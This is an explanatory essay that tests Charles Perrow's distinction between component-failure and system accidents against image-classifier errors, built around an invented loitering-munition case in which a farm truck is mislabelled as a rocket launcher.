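# Neural-network misperception: component failure or system accident in Charles Perrow's theory

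## Perrow's two kinds of accident and how a trained network goes wrong

Neural-network misperception is an error in labelling or detection that a trained network makes even though the sensor works and the software runs as written. For example, the network may label a civilian vehicle as military or miss a pedestrian in a sharp camera image. Such errors matter most where a machine acts on the output, as driver-assistance systems and target-recognising weapons do.

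Charles Perrow, a sociologist at Yale, developed the best-known scheme for classifying technical accidents after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. He published it in *Normal Accidents* in 1984, with a second edition in 1999. He distinguished component failure accidents, in which things go wrong along a path the designers had foreseen, from system accidents, in which several failures combine in a way nobody foresaw. The category affects the remedy. Engineers can often deal with a component failure by improving the weak component or adding a spare, but Perrow argued that spares and extra safety devices can make a system accident more likely because they add parts that can interact.

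Perrow based his scheme on reactors, chemical plants, ships and aircraft, whose parts appear on drawings. A trained network does not fit the scheme neatly. Engineers install it as one item, like a radio, but its output comes from a very large number of numerical settings that no person chose individually. Accident researchers have seldom published arguments about which of the two categories its mistakes belong to.

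### Levels, incidents and accidents

Perrow describes a system at four levels. A part is the smallest item, such as a valve or a meter. A unit is a collection of parts that does one job, such as a steam generator. Several units make up a subsystem, such as the secondary cooling loop of a nuclear plant, which includes the steam generator, pumps, piping and water-purifying equipment. The system is the whole plant, with perhaps one or two dozen subsystems. *Book Review Normal Accidents*, written for a university course, describes these levels and also assigns people to them. A miner counts as a part and a reactor operator as a subsystem, while the population downwind of a plant is outside the system, among the consequences.

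Perrow defines an accident as an unintended, non-trivial event that damages people or objects and disrupts a subsystem or the whole system. He calls a disruption confined to a part or unit an incident, even if operators have to reduce output or shut the plant down. Designers often place safety devices such as redundant pumps at the boundary between units and subsystems, so whether an incident becomes an accident often depends on how those devices behave.

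System accidents make up a small share of the total. According to the same course review, American nuclear utilities filed roughly 3,000 event reports a year, and Perrow considered about 90 percent of them incidents. He thought perhaps 5 or 10 percent of the remaining 300 or so accidents were system accidents, or 15 to 30 a year.

### What separates the two kinds

Perrow writes that component failure accidents "involve one or more component failures (part, unit, or subsystem)" linked in an "anticipated sequence". System accidents "involve the unanticipated interaction of multiple failures". A system accident requires several failures, but a component failure accident can have several too, so the distinction is not one failure against many, as people often summarize it. The types differ in whether anyone anticipated how the failures would interact.

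Even specialists tend to simplify Perrow's definition. Downer's *Anatomy of a Disaster* (2010) describes component failure accidents as cases where one failure causes others through predictable relationships. This keeps the predictability but assumes a single initial fault. Perrow's own earlier terms may have encouraged this simplification. In *Normal Accident at Three Mile Island* (1981), he contrasted the normal accident with a "discrete" one, which generally involves one equipment failure, one limited design error or one operator's mistake, and which backup systems then contain. The definition in his later book counts failures differently and emphasises how they are linked.

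A complex system can have a component failure accident, as the partial meltdown of the Fermi breeder reactor in Michigan shows. At the insistence of a safety committee, the builders had added pieces of zirconium sheet metal as a precaution, but they did not fasten them well enough and left them off the blueprints. The liquid sodium coolant tore one piece loose and carried it to a spot where it blocked the flow, and some of the fuel overheated and melted. Poor design, careless construction and bad documentation all contributed, and the reactor was complex and tightly coupled. Perrow nevertheless classed the event as a component failure accident, according to the course review. Showing that a technology is complex therefore does not by itself show that its accidents are system accidents.

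The scale of a disaster does not determine whether it was a system accident. In his encyclopedia article *Accidents, Normal* (2001), Perrow discussed the Challenger shuttle, the Chernobyl reactor, the Exxon Valdez oil spill and the Bhopal gas leak, which killed between 4,000 and 10,000 people. He counted none of them as true system accidents, because designers, managers and workers had made large and avoidable mistakes.

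### Sources of failure, and Three Mile Island

Both kinds of accident begin with a failure, which Perrow says can start in any of six places: design, equipment, procedures, operators, supplies and materials, and environment (DEPOSE). The reading notes *normal accidents, Charles Perrow, 1999* (2022) reproduce the list. Since none of the six can be perfect, Perrow expects small failures all the time, and he expects backups, buffers and alarms to absorb nearly all of them. A system accident happens when several small failures, often from different sources, combine in a way that the safeguards do not cover.

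Perrow's main example is the accident at Unit 2 of Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania, on March 28, 1979. Two pumps in the secondary cooling system stopped, probably because about a cup of leaked water had set off a false control signal. Emergency pumps started, but their flow was blocked by valves that workers had closed during maintenance two days before. A repair tag hid one of the two lights that would have shown this. Pressure in the reactor rose, and a relief valve opened to lower it but then stuck open. A light on the control panel indicated that the valve had closed, because the light registered the command to close, not the valve's position. All of this took thirteen seconds. Over 140 minutes, about a third of the coolant drained through the valve.

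Meanwhile the operators saw the level rising in a tank called the pressurizer and cut back the emergency cooling water, as they had been trained to do. That made things worse, and over half of the core melted. Perrow judges in his encyclopedia article that the staff could easily have handled any one of the four failures alone. They could not handle all four together, with instruments that accurately measured something other than what they needed to know.

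The word "unanticipated" is also hard to apply to this case, because some people had anticipated much of what happened. In the 1981 article, Perrow describes an engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority whose report, sent to the regulator in November 1977, set out the dynamics of the later accident with remarkable accuracy. Two months before that, the same type of valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators there had also cut back the cooling water. The plant was running at about nine percent of capacity and came to no harm. Perrow answers that such warnings stand out only afterwards, from among thousands of reports that nobody could have acted on. If so, "unanticipated" seems to mean that the design, the procedures and the training made no provision for the sequence, even if someone had written it down. That is an inference from how he uses the word. Much of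 the dispute over neural networks depends on it, since engineers know that networks make mistakes but often cannot tell which ones.

### Interactive complexity and tight coupling

Two properties make a system prone to system accidents. The first is interactive complexity, which *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) defines as the potential for unfamiliar, unplanned or unexpected interactions between components, leading to events that people cannot see or cannot immediately understand. An unplanned interaction that is plain to see does not count. In Perrow's example, a crane's cable snaps above a boiler. Nobody planned for the load to hit the boiler, but the operator understands at once what is going to happen. Perrow contrasts this with the tanker *Dauntless Colocotronis*, which scraped a submerged wreck in the Mississippi. The gash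 happened to be where an oil tank adjoined the pump room. Oil seeped into the pump room, warmed up, ran along a shaft into the engine room, evaporated there and exploded. The crew could not have known that a slight jar to the hull had connected the cargo to the engines.

Tight coupling is the absence of slack between parts. Processes run fast, nobody can pause them, and operators cannot isolate a failed part before it affects the next one. People have time to improvise a repair or find a substitute in a loosely coupled system, but in a tightly coupled one they have only the remedies that the designers built in.

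Complexity and coupling vary independently. Perrow calls a dam tightly coupled but linear, meaning that its parts affect each other in expected or visible ways. When a dam gives way, no one can stop the damage from spreading, but people understand what is happening. A university is complex and loosely coupled, and a nuclear plant is complex and tightly coupled. Both properties are matters of degree. Most interactions in any system are linear, and the course review estimates that the share is perhaps 90 percent in a vulnerable system and 99 percent in a safe one. The "normal" in "normal accident" means that the liability to such accidents is built into the system, not that they happen often. In the extracts from the second edition, Perrow compares this with death, which is normal for us although each of us dies only once.

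### How an image classifier is trained and run

An image classifier is a program that takes in a picture and gives out a label from a fixed list. To the computer, the picture is a grid of numbers for the brightness and colour of each point. The neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic in layers. Each small computing element in a layer takes numbers from the layer before, multiplies each by a setting called a weight, adds the results together with a constant, and passes on the total if it is positive and zero if it is not:

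output = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b)

Here the x's are the incoming numbers, the w's are the weights and b is the constant. A single element does little of interest, but image networks commonly contain millions of weights, and a network's behaviour depends on their values.

Engineers do not choose those values. They start with random ones and collect a large set of pictures that people have labelled. The computer runs a batch of pictures through the network and calculates a penalty, which is large when the network gives a low probability to the correct label. A common choice is

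penalty = −log(probability of the correct label)

The computer then works backwards through the layers to find how the penalty would change if each weight rose or fell slightly, and adjusts every weight a little to lower the penalty. It repeats this over the whole collection many times. When the error rate stops improving, the engineers freeze the weights and measure performance on labelled pictures kept out of training. Nobody writes down what a truck or a rocket launcher is. The procedure strengthens the network's reliance on any feature of the pictures that helps lower the penalty, whether or not that feature has anything to do with the object.

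In use, the weights stay fixed and a new picture makes one pass through the layers. In a typical network the first layers respond to edges and patches of colour, later ones to textures and shapes that resemble wheels or tubes, and the last layer gives each label a score. The software converts the scores into probabilities by raising the number e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and dividing by the total:

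probability of label i = e^(score i) / sum of e^(score) over all labels

It then outputs the label with the highest probability. The probabilities always add up to one, so a picture unlike anything in the training set still gets one of the labels, unless the engineers have added a rule for rejecting doubtful cases.

### A farm truck with a load of pipes

In an invented case, an army uses a loitering munition, a small armed drone that circles over an area until its software finds a target and then dives on it. Its classifier has three labels: rocket launcher, civilian truck, and other. In the training pictures, most of the launchers were seen from above on bare ground, and most of the civilian trucks were on roads. A farmer parks a truck loaded with irrigation pipes on a dry, ploughed field, and the drone passes overhead.

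Suppose the last layer gives the launcher label a score of 4.1, the truck label 1.8 and the third label 0. The formula turns these into about 90, 9 and 1 percent, and the munition dives. Suppose also that 3 of the launcher's 4.1 points come from features that respond to bare soil seen from above, and only 1.1 from the row of pipes and the rest of the vehicle. Without the soil's 3 points, the launcher falls to 30 percent and the truck leads with 60, so the same truck with the same load would have been safe on a road. In a real network the contributions rarely separate so neatly. Researchers call a correlation like the one between launchers and bare soil a shortcut.

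Nothing in the munition broke. The camera was in focus, the processor calculated correctly, and the weights had not changed since delivery. By contrast, Perrow describes a false missile alert caused by the failure of a 46-cent chip in a device that routed messages for NORAD, the American and Canadian air-defence command. The device constantly sent a test message in the same format as a real warning, with a zero for the number of missiles, and the faulty chip changed the zero to a 2. Some command posts received warning of an attack. The staff established that it was false in under three minutes, and eventually found the chip. A technician who took the munition apart would find no faulty chip, and could run the farmer's picture through the network again and get the same answer.

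### Two questions about one error

The wrong label and the strike are different events, and Perrow's categories were made for events like the strike. The label is a number inside one module. If a supervisor had looked at the picture and called off the dive, nobody would have been hurt, and in Perrow's terms the error would have been at most an "incident". The strike destroys the truck and may kill the farmer, which brings it much closer to his definition of an accident. Even so, the definition does not fit easily, because the munition explodes as designed and suffers no damage its makers did not intend. The disruption to the system is that the weapon has hit something its operators did not mean to hit.

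Asking whether "the misperception" is a component failure or a system accident therefore combines two questions. The first is whether the wrong label is the failure of a part, like the stuck valve, or the result of unanticipated interactions inside the network. The second is whether the designers had foreseen the path from the wrong label to the explosion. The answers can differ. If the designers had listed false targets as a hazard and had relied on a supervisor who was out of radio contact that morning, the strike followed an anticipated sequence, however complex the interactions inside the network were. If the wrong label combined with an outdated map and a software update that hid a warning from the supervisor, and nobody had thought of that combination, the strike looks like a system accident even to an analyst who treats the network as a single part.

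The classification also depends heavily on where the analyst draws the system's boundary. According to the abstract of *Is the Normal Accidents perspective falsifiable?*, an analyst may be able to define a system so that a normal accident did or did not take place. Ladkin, who writes on the analysis of aviation accidents, similarly warns that the division of a system into components "is not a given". An analyst who draws the boundary around the whole munition can treat the network as one unit among several. If the boundary is drawn around the network, the analyst has to look for parts among the layers and weights, and can point only to a wrong output, not to damage. Hopkins complains in *The limits of normal accident theory* that Perrow's concepts are too loosely defined to show what the theory covers, and that is a practical problem here.

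The farm truck case also doesn't fit clearly into any one of the six sources of failure. The choice of training pictures looks like design. The pictures themselves could count as supplies and materials, since the engineers made the network out of them, and the ploughed field belongs to the environment. Dulac and colleagues raise a more basic difficulty in a footnote, which is that Perrow concentrated on accidents that result from failures, while accidents can also come from components that all work but interact unsafely. Both of Perrow's definitions contain the word "failure", so an analyst has to decide whether a wrong label from an undamaged network is a failure before either definition can apply.

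## The case for calling misperception a component failure

Reliability engineers Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues (2004), in *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, define a failure as any departure of a system's service from correct service. They judge correctness by what the system is for, not by its written specification, because the specification may be wrong. A classifier that labels a farm truck as a rocket launcher has therefore failed, even if all its hardware and code worked as its makers intended.

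If the wrong label is a failure, it can be called a component failure because the network is a single part of the weapon. The weapon's builder receives the network as one item that takes in a picture and outputs a label and a probability. The builder can replace it with a newer version without redesigning the airframe or the warhead. Everyone involved also knows that a wrong label leads to an attack on the wrong target.

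Engineers can also measure how often the network errs. If it mislabels 100 of 10,000 test pictures, the 95 percent confidence interval for its error rate is about 0.8 to 1.2 percent, provided the test pictures are a fair sample of what the weapon will encounter. A buyer can write a maximum error rate into the contract, as for a fuse, and reject a network that exceeds it.

### Fault, error and failure

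Avižienis and colleagues distinguish failures, errors and faults, which people often call by one name. A failure happens at the boundary of a system, where its users receive something wrong. An error is a wrong state inside the system that may lead to a failure. A fault is the cause of an error, and it can lie dormant for years until an input, which they call the activation pattern, activates it.

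By these definitions, the fault in the farm truck case is a set of weights that raise the launcher score when the image shows bare soil. Training introduced this fault, which lay dormant as long as the trucks below were on roads. The loaded truck on the ploughed field activated it. The error was the high launcher score in the last layer, and the failure occurred when the classifier passed the label "rocket launcher" to the rest of the munition.

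Avižienis and colleagues treat the failure of a component as a fault in the system that contains it. The wrong label is therefore a fault in the munition, which now has a false target in its memory, and the munition fails when it dives on the truck. If a supervisor calls off the dive, the error stays inside the munition, and only the classifier has failed. On this account, the label and the strike are separate steps in one sequence, and the network is an ordinary component.

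In the same account, each component is itself a system of smaller components. The analyst stops dividing at a component, and treats it as atomic, when its further structure "cannot be discerned, or is not of interest and can be ignored". An army that buys a classifier may treat it as atomic for both reasons.

Perrow counts whole subsystems and even people as components, so his scheme also allows a neural network to be one. Nobody can trace an operator's misreading of a dial through the operator's brain, yet the operator still counts as a component. It is hard to see why a network's complexity should disqualify it.

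A neural network can have unknown faults and still count as a component. Avižienis and colleagues note that ready-made components may arrive with undiscovered faults and with incomplete or incorrect specifications. Engineers treat microprocessors as components even though manufacturers often find design faults after production has started and publish lists of them, called errata, throughout the chip's life.

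This argument's weakness is that the stopping rule depends on what the analyst wants to know. The army may have no interest in the inside of the network, but the company that trained it and has to correct it has a great deal. The rule allows the army to stop its analysis at the network, but it doesn't show that the company is wrong to look inside.

### The path from the label to the strike

Perrow's definition also requires that the designers anticipated the sequence. Weapons designers plainly did, at least in outline. *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016), a report for the Center for a New American Security, quotes a 2012 US Department of Defense policy that defines an "unintended engagement" as a use of force that damages people or objects the operators did not mean to target. The policy is meant to make failures that could lead to such engagements less likely and less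 harmful.

This strike may still count as a component failure accident even though nobody anticipated its particular details, such as the pipes and the ploughed field. Perrow classed the Fermi reactor meltdown as a component failure accident. Nobody had predicted the loose piece of zirconium, but any reactor engineer knew that fuel overheats if something blocks the coolant. One can infer from his example that designers have to foresee where a failure leads, but not what will cause it, for an accident to belong in this category.

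The speed of a munition's dive does not count against the component view either. Perrow writes in *Accidents, Normal* that when a dam collapses, "a component simply failed", even though nobody can stop the collapse once it begins. A munition that dives a second after its classifier labels an object a launcher also leaves no time for anyone to intervene.

Still, designers can miss simple paths from failure to harm. Williams and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures*, advise analysts to estimate the worst damage an AI component could do by imagining that a hostile person controls it. They applied this to a robot vacuum cleaner and estimated that its movements could do at most a few hundred dollars of damage. They later added a footnote about a similar robot that had tangled itself in the hair of someone sleeping on the floor, and paramedics had to free the person. The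 path from a wrong label to a wrong strike is easier to foresee than that accident, but a network whose output also feeds maps, other weapons or commanders' reports has more paths to check.

### One targeting error in four weapons

Scharre compares four weapons that attack radars and could all use the same sensor and targeting algorithm. Two exist. The HARM is an American missile that a crew fires at a known or likely radar, and the Harpy is an Israeli munition that circles over an area until it detects one. The other two are hypothetical drones that could return to base. One would need a person to approve each target, and the other would not. Scharre then supposes that the algorithm in each weapon mistakes friendly or civilian objects for enemy radars.

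| Weapon | What a person decides | Time in the air | Wrong targets it could hit |
|---|---|---|---|
| HARM missile | Which radar to fire at | About 4.5 minutes | One |
| Harpy munition | Which area to search | More than 2.5 hours | One |
| Drone with human approval | Each target | Long patrols over a wide area | One for each mistaken approval |
| Drone without human approval | Which area to search | Perhaps 8 to 24 hours | As many as it has missiles |

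The HARM does the least damage because a civilian object would have to be in the seeker's view during the short time it is active. The Harpy has far longer to come across one, and its operators may be unable to recall it. A person who notices the first drone's mistakes can stop approving targets, but the second drone could go on attacking until it ran out of missiles.

The same error rate can lead to very different numbers of wrong strikes, depending on the weapon. Suppose, hypothetically, that the algorithm mistakes a civilian radar for an enemy one once in every 100 it examines, and that each radar is a separate chance. A HARM that examines one civilian radar has a 1 percent chance of attacking it. A Harpy that passes over 50, and finds no real target first, has about a 40 percent chance of attacking one of them (1 − 0.99⁵⁰). A drone that carries six missiles, fires without human approval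 and examines 300 would make about three wrong strikes on average.

Scharre treats the seeker's mistake as engineers treat a part that may break, though he does not use Perrow's categories. He takes the failure as given and asks how far its effects can spread. That depends on the size of the search area, the flying time, the number of missiles and the point at which a human decides, all of which designers and commanders can control without knowing why the seeker errs. His seekers detect radars and need not contain a neural network, so the example applies to image classifiers by analogy.

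Scharre points out that identical weapons are likely to share the same software flaw, so a military has to consider the total damage that all the weapons of that type in operation could do, even if it can contain the damage from any one of them. A bad batch of parts poses the same problem, which engineers handle with a recall, although a recall may come too late for munitions already in the air.

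### Adding a second identification system

Engineers rarely expect a component to be perfect. They expect to know its failure rate, and they add a second component if the rate is too high. Suppose a weapon may fire only if the network and a separate identification system both report a launcher, and suppose each wrongly reports one for every 100 civilian trucks it examines. According to the *Applied R&M Manual for Defence Systems*, a handbook on reliability methods, failures are independent if the probability that they all happen is the simple product of their separate probabilities. Then

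probability that both err = 1/100 × 1/100 = 1/10,000

Out of 10,000 trucks, the network mislabels 100. The second system also has a 1 percent error rate, and its errors are independent of the network's, so it mislabels one of those 100. The weapon therefore attacks one truck in 10,000 instead of one in 100. A third independent system with the same error rate would reduce this to one in a million.

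The extra check also makes the weapon miss more real launchers. If each system misses one in 100, the weapon will hold its fire on about 2 percent of them (1 − 0.99 × 0.99). And at a rate of one mistaken attack per 10,000 civilian trucks, a force whose weapons examine a million of them should still expect to attack about 100.

The figure is correct only if the two systems err independently, and it rises if they tend to err on the same trucks. Avižienis and colleagues explain that two copies of one design protect well against physical faults, assuming that pieces of hardware wear out or break at different times. Two copies don't protect against a design fault that the same input always activates, so the second channel needs a separate design. Another copy of the network would make the same mistake about the farmer's truck. A radar with its own software or a person looking at the picture would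 be a better second system, though in the first of two Patriot missile shootdowns of friendly aircraft in 2003, a separate identification system and a human operator both failed to correct the weapon's mistake.

If the calculation is correct, the network's errors fit Perrow's idea of component failures very well. They are frequent, known and mostly harmless, because the safeguards catch all but a few.

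### Opacity and the sealed relay

Many people would reject this argument, saying that nobody can see why the network gave the wrong label. Williams and Yampolskiy give this objection some support. They describe a normal accident as one in which the operators cannot comprehend the events and interactions, and they expect more such accidents as AI components make systems harder to understand. The mistakes can be baffling. Scharre reports an experiment by Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune in which image classifiers labeled pictures as animals and other objects with more than 99.6 percent confidence, though the pictures look to people like static or wavy lines.

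Opacity alone cannot turn an error into a system accident. Manufacturers often seal relays, which are switches operated by a small electric current, in plastic cases. If a relay's contacts stick together, the motor it controls keeps running, and the operator cannot see why. The maintenance crew replaces the relay, and few people would call the event a system accident.

Perrow's point about incomprehensibility concerns interactions, not whether an operator can see inside one part. The university *Book Review* of his work quotes him as saying that these interactions are "not only unexpected, but are incomprehensible for some critical period of time". The operators at Three Mile Island knew what a relief valve was, but not what several failures were doing to the reactor together. Avižienis and colleagues even give an analyst's inability to discern something's internal structure as a reason for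 treating it as one component.

However, the network, unlike the relay, is largely opaque to its maker as well as its operator. The relay's maker can cut it open and knows that it fails by sticking or by not closing, usually after long use or an overload. A network with three labels can make only six kinds of mistake, since each of three kinds of object can receive either of two wrong labels, but no one can list the scenes that will produce them.

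A defender of the component view can answer that containment does not require a list of what causes the errors. A rule that forbids attacks within 500 metres of a farm protects the farmer whether bare soil, a shadow or a cracked lens caused the error. This answer works well for safeguards that do not depend on what the network sees. It is weaker for a test score or a second camera, because an engineer who does not know which scenes cause mistakes cannot be sure that the test pictures include them or that the second camera handles them correctly.

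### Who holds this view

No author seems to defend the component view outright against the alternatives. Williams and Yampolskiy come closest when they write of an AI that "its failure as a component should be anticipated". They recommend a way to take the AI offline and, if the wider system cannot stop and operators cannot easily correct mistakes, a backup that does not use AI. But they also describe an AI as both a component and a system with dangers of its own, and they advise analysts to repeat the analysis with the boundary in different places. After discussing his four weapons, Scharre argues that complex, tightly coupled weapons are bound to have normal accidents. He also distinguishes malfunctions from "system failures", which come from unanticipated interactions between elements.

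Engineering practice implicitly treats misperception as a component failure. A team that sets a maximum error rate for a network, runs an acceptance test, adds a second sensor and installs an updated version is treating the network as a component, even if no one on the team has thought about Perrow's categories.

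## The case for treating the network as a complex system in itself

A buyer can treat a network as one component, but when it labels a farm truck as a rocket launcher, the engineers who trained it have to look inside. They find many small computing elements whose outputs combine in ways nobody planned. That looks like interactive complexity, and an analyst who accepts the description can treat the network as the system and the elements as its parts. On this view, a wrong label is not itself an accident, but it comes about in the way a system accident does.

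### Who places the complexity inside the network

The United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) made an early version of this argument in *Safety, Unintentional Risk and Accidents in the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2016), a paper written for governments. In a passage on hidden interactions in machine learning, UNIDIR attributes the effectiveness of neural networks to their mathematical properties and to "complex relationships between opaque internal parameters", which even the people running the networks do not fully understand. It adds that nobody can formally prove how such a system will behave, and that machine learning systems "tend to be tightly coupled". However, the paper's diagram of possible causes of failure lists hidden interactions separately from civilian objects that a weapon may wrongly identify as targets. Treating a wrong identification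 as a hidden interaction is therefore an inference from the paper.

Feldman, Dant and Massey (2019), in *Integrating Artificial Intelligence into Weapon Systems*, are more specific about where such accidents could arise. Each layer of a network turns a picture into a list of numbers, which gives its position in a "latent space" with hundreds or thousands of dimensions. The training pictures cover only part of this space, and nobody has checked what labels the network gives elsewhere. Feldman and colleagues write that these "unobserved regions" are "prone to normal accidents", which they expect wherever components are densely connected, tightly coupled and opaque. They assert this in one passage without arguing for it. Their main worry is an enemy who searches the regions for inputs that cause errors. That would be an attack, not an accident, but the farmer's truck could land in the same region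 by chance.

The most concrete argument comes from language software. Bianchi, Cercas Curry and Hovy (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence Accidents Waiting to Happen?*, recall that early translation programs used separate stages to mark the parts of speech, replace the words and produce the right word endings. Engineers put checks on each stage, and these caught errors before they could spread. A modern network does the whole job without these checks.

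The same change could matter for the munition. An older recognition program might have outlined the vehicle, measured the tubes, and looked for the mount that raises them. An engineer could have added a rule rejecting tubes without a mount, which would have excluded the farmer's pipes. Engineers can read the numbers between a network's layers just as easily, but nobody knows what values they should have, so nobody can write such a rule.

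Maas (2018), in *Regulating for ‘normal AI accidents’*, calls neural networks "intrinsically opaque" and argues that AI systems meet all the criteria for normal accidents, but he mostly analyses the combination of sensors, algorithms and human operators. Williams and Yampolskiy don't examine the network's interior either, because their proposed 1 to 5 scores for coupling and complexity measure an AI's links to its surroundings. The munition's classifier would probably get a high coupling score however its layers were arranged, because its output starts the dive.

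These five works are not all independent. Maas cites the UNIDIR paper, which he credits to John Borrie, for his claims about opacity and formal proof, and Bianchi and colleagues cite Maas. None of the five seems to test an individual wrong label against Perrow's definitions.

Bianchi and colleagues and UNIDIR also disagree about coupling. Bianchi and colleagues consider current AI models complex but not tightly coupled, since few systems fed one model's output into another when they wrote in 2022. UNIDIR calls machine learning systems tightly coupled because many applications use a single network that is largely opaque after training. The disagreement is mostly about scope, since Bianchi and colleagues consider links between models while UNIDIR considers a single model. UNIDIR's reason is also weak, because opacity bears on complexity, and an opaque system can still have plenty of slack.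 But judging coupling by links between models has an odd consequence. If each stage of an old translation program had been a separate model, the program would count as more tightly coupled than the single network that replaced it, even though the network lost the checks that could have stopped an error.

### The farm truck as a sum of three features

A simplified version of the farm truck case shows what an interaction inside a network might look like. Suppose the munition's software computes one score, and labels a vehicle a launcher if the score is above zero. Three features contribute to the score, and each is either present (1) or absent (0):

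launcher score = 1.0 × tubes + 0.8 × bare ground + 0.6 × overhead view − 2.0

| Features present | Score | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Tubes, bare ground, overhead view | +0.4 | Launcher |
| Tubes, bare ground | −0.2 | Not a launcher |
| Tubes, overhead view | −0.4 | Not a launcher |
| Bare ground, overhead view | −0.6 | Not a launcher |

The farmer's truck has all three features and gets the wrong label. It would have been safe if he had parked on a road, if he had been carrying hay, or if the drone had approached low and from the side. Each feature is accurate, since the truck does carry a row of tubes, the soil is bare, and the drone is overhead. Only the combination is misleading. In *Accidents, Normal*, Perrow writes that the Three Mile Island plant sent its operators "correct, but misleading, indications", and the phrase fits these features. A real launcher in the same field would also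 score +0.4, and the label would be right.

The example is too simple in one respect. Each feature adds the same amount whatever the others do, so an engineer could measure the three contributions separately, add them up and predict the mistake. A network that worked like this would be decomposable, and the three features would combine without really interacting. Real networks apply the max(0, …) rule in every layer, and this changes the picture. Suppose an element in an earlier layer responds to bare ground and the overhead view together:

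combination = max(0, bare ground + overhead view − 1)

launcher score = 1.0 × tubes + 1.4 × combination − 2.0

The combination equals 1 if both features are present and 0 otherwise. The farmer's truck scores +0.4 as before. But now neither bare ground nor the overhead view adds anything alone, so an engineer who tested them one at a time would conclude that neither matters.

The notes in *normal accidents, Charles Perrow, 1999* describe the same kind of trap in a chemical plant. A furnace's startup procedure assumed that lowering the fuel pressure would directly affect the outlet temperature. Over part of the range it did not, because fuel beyond what the air supply could burn passed through unburned. Operators who watched only the temperature could easily misjudge how far to reduce the pressure.

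Maas argues that opacity prevents operators from learning from close calls, because it may be unclear what a close call in an AI system would look like. The table also illustrates this problem. A truck with pipes on bare ground, seen from the side, scores −0.2, and the software reports no launcher. Unless someone has kept the scores, nobody learns how close the truck came to being attacked. At Davis-Besse, by contrast, people noticed and reported the stuck valve.

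### Perrow's features inside a network

Perrow's encyclopedia article lists eight features of complex systems and six of tightly coupled ones, and size isn't among them. In his book, he warns that a complex system, such as a university, need not have many components or advanced technology, so a network's millions of weights aren't enough to show that it is complex.

Several of Perrow's eight features of complex systems clearly hold inside a network. One is interconnected subsystems, since an element in one layer usually feeds many elements in the next, although researchers have had some success in finding separable parts. Common-mode connections are plentiful. One element that responds to long parallel lines may feed the features for tubes, ladders and railings, and if the furrows of a ploughed field activate it, all three go wrong together. The shared cause may also lie outside the network.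 A drone that flies high over farmland activates the bare-ground and overhead features at once. Perrow considers the environment a source of such failures in every system, even the most linear. Maas uses "common-mode" more loosely, for failures whose origin is hard to trace.

Of Perrow's characteristics of complex systems, limited understanding fits neural networks best. Perrow remarks that in many processes that transform materials, "we generally know what works, but sometimes do not know why". That is a fair description of training, because engineers know that the procedure lowers the error rate but not which combinations of features the network has learned to use. UNIDIR called the techniques for identifying these combinations crude in 2016, and researchers have improved them since.

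Perrow's "multiple and interacting controls" apply to the engineers who correct a network, since nobody adjusts its weights in use. Suppose they lower the bare-ground weight in the simple sum from 0.8 to 0.3 to protect the farmer. His truck then scores −0.1, but so does a real launcher in the same field, and the munition ignores both. They also can't easily replace the bare-ground feature with a better one from another network, because the later layers are fitted to the existing one. This matches another item on Perrow's list, limited substitutions.

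Proximity applies to the picture, where the soil affects the truck's label only because both are in the frame. It hardly applies to the machine, where nothing leaks from one element to its neighbour as oil leaked into the pump room of the *Dauntless Colocotronis*.

An ordinary image classifier has no feedback loops. Engineers call it feedforward because the numbers move only from the first layer to the last. Training is a feedback loop, since each error changes the weights, but it ends when the engineers freeze them. A loop can cause unpredictable behaviour even in a single device. Williams and Yampolskiy give the example of some industrial controllers that adjust their own coefficients while they run. Such a controller could work normally for a long time, burst into oscillation, and then settle down again. During the quiet period its input varied too little to determine the coefficients,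 so they drifted until the oscillation supplied enough variation to correct them. Designers could not predict this because it happened only when the controller was running a real plant. A classifier with frozen weights cannot drift like this, but the munition as a whole has a loop, since it turns towards what its software has labelled a launcher and then takes a new picture.

Indirect information is the hardest of the eight to judge. At Three Mile Island, the relief valve's indicator light misled the operators. Engineers can record every number in every layer of a network exactly and replay the case as often as they like, so in that sense their information is far better than any reactor operator's. But they can't tell what a value of 0.8 in some element of the twentieth layer represents just by reading it. The interactions are visible but still hard to understand, which Perrow's contrast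 between hidden and visible interactions doesn't really cover.

The results for tight coupling are mixed as well. The order of calculation never varies, there is only one route to the answer, and no substitute is available if an element goes wrong. But the time pressure comes from the munition, not from the calculation, which could be paused. A computer could stop after the tenth layer, store the numbers for a week, and then carry on to the same answer, whereas a reactor core that has lost its cooling water keeps heating up.

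There is also some slack between the elements. The max(0, …) rule is a kind of buffer. An element whose total falls below zero passes nothing on, so a small disturbance often goes no further. The −2.0 in the truck example lets the software tolerate any two of the three features on a harmless truck. Engineers often train networks with randomly chosen elements switched off, a method called dropout, so that the result doesn't depend too heavily on any one of them.

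Considered on its own, an image classifier looks fairly complex and only moderately tightly coupled. There is no agreed way to combine fourteen features into an overall rating, and Saurin complains in a taxonomy of interactions that Perrow's two dimensions are "hardly operationalized as metrics".

### The objection from the fixed sequence

A critic can argue that a feedforward classifier is a linear system in Perrow's sense. Each layer feeds the next in a fixed order, and every element does the same arithmetic on each pass. Perrow associates linear interactions with an expected production sequence, and an assembly line is one of his standard examples of a linear system.

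The objection confuses tight coupling with linearity. Perrow lists "invariant sequences" as a feature of tightly coupled systems, not of linear ones. A system can have a fixed order and still have complex interactions, as a nuclear plant does.

Linear interactions, in Perrow's sense, are expected or easy to see, while complex interactions were "not designed into the system by anybody". The munition's makers chose the order of the layers but not which features would combine. Nobody at the company decided that bare soil and altitude together should count for more than a row of tubes, but in the version of the truck example with the combined feature, they add 1.4 to the score and the tubes add 1.0.

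The sequence also branches. If each layer has 100 elements, and each element feeds all 100 in the next layer, a signal from one element can reach the final score through three further layers by 100 × 100 × 100 routes, or a million. The picture determines which routes carry a signal, because an element that outputs zero blocks every route through it. Perrow lists "branching paths" as a feature of complex interactions.

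The effects are also out of proportion to their causes, whereas in linear interactions, according to Saurin's account of Perrow, effects are proportional to causes. When the drone moves from the side to directly overhead, the launcher score in the combined version rises by 1.4 if the soil is bare and does not change otherwise.

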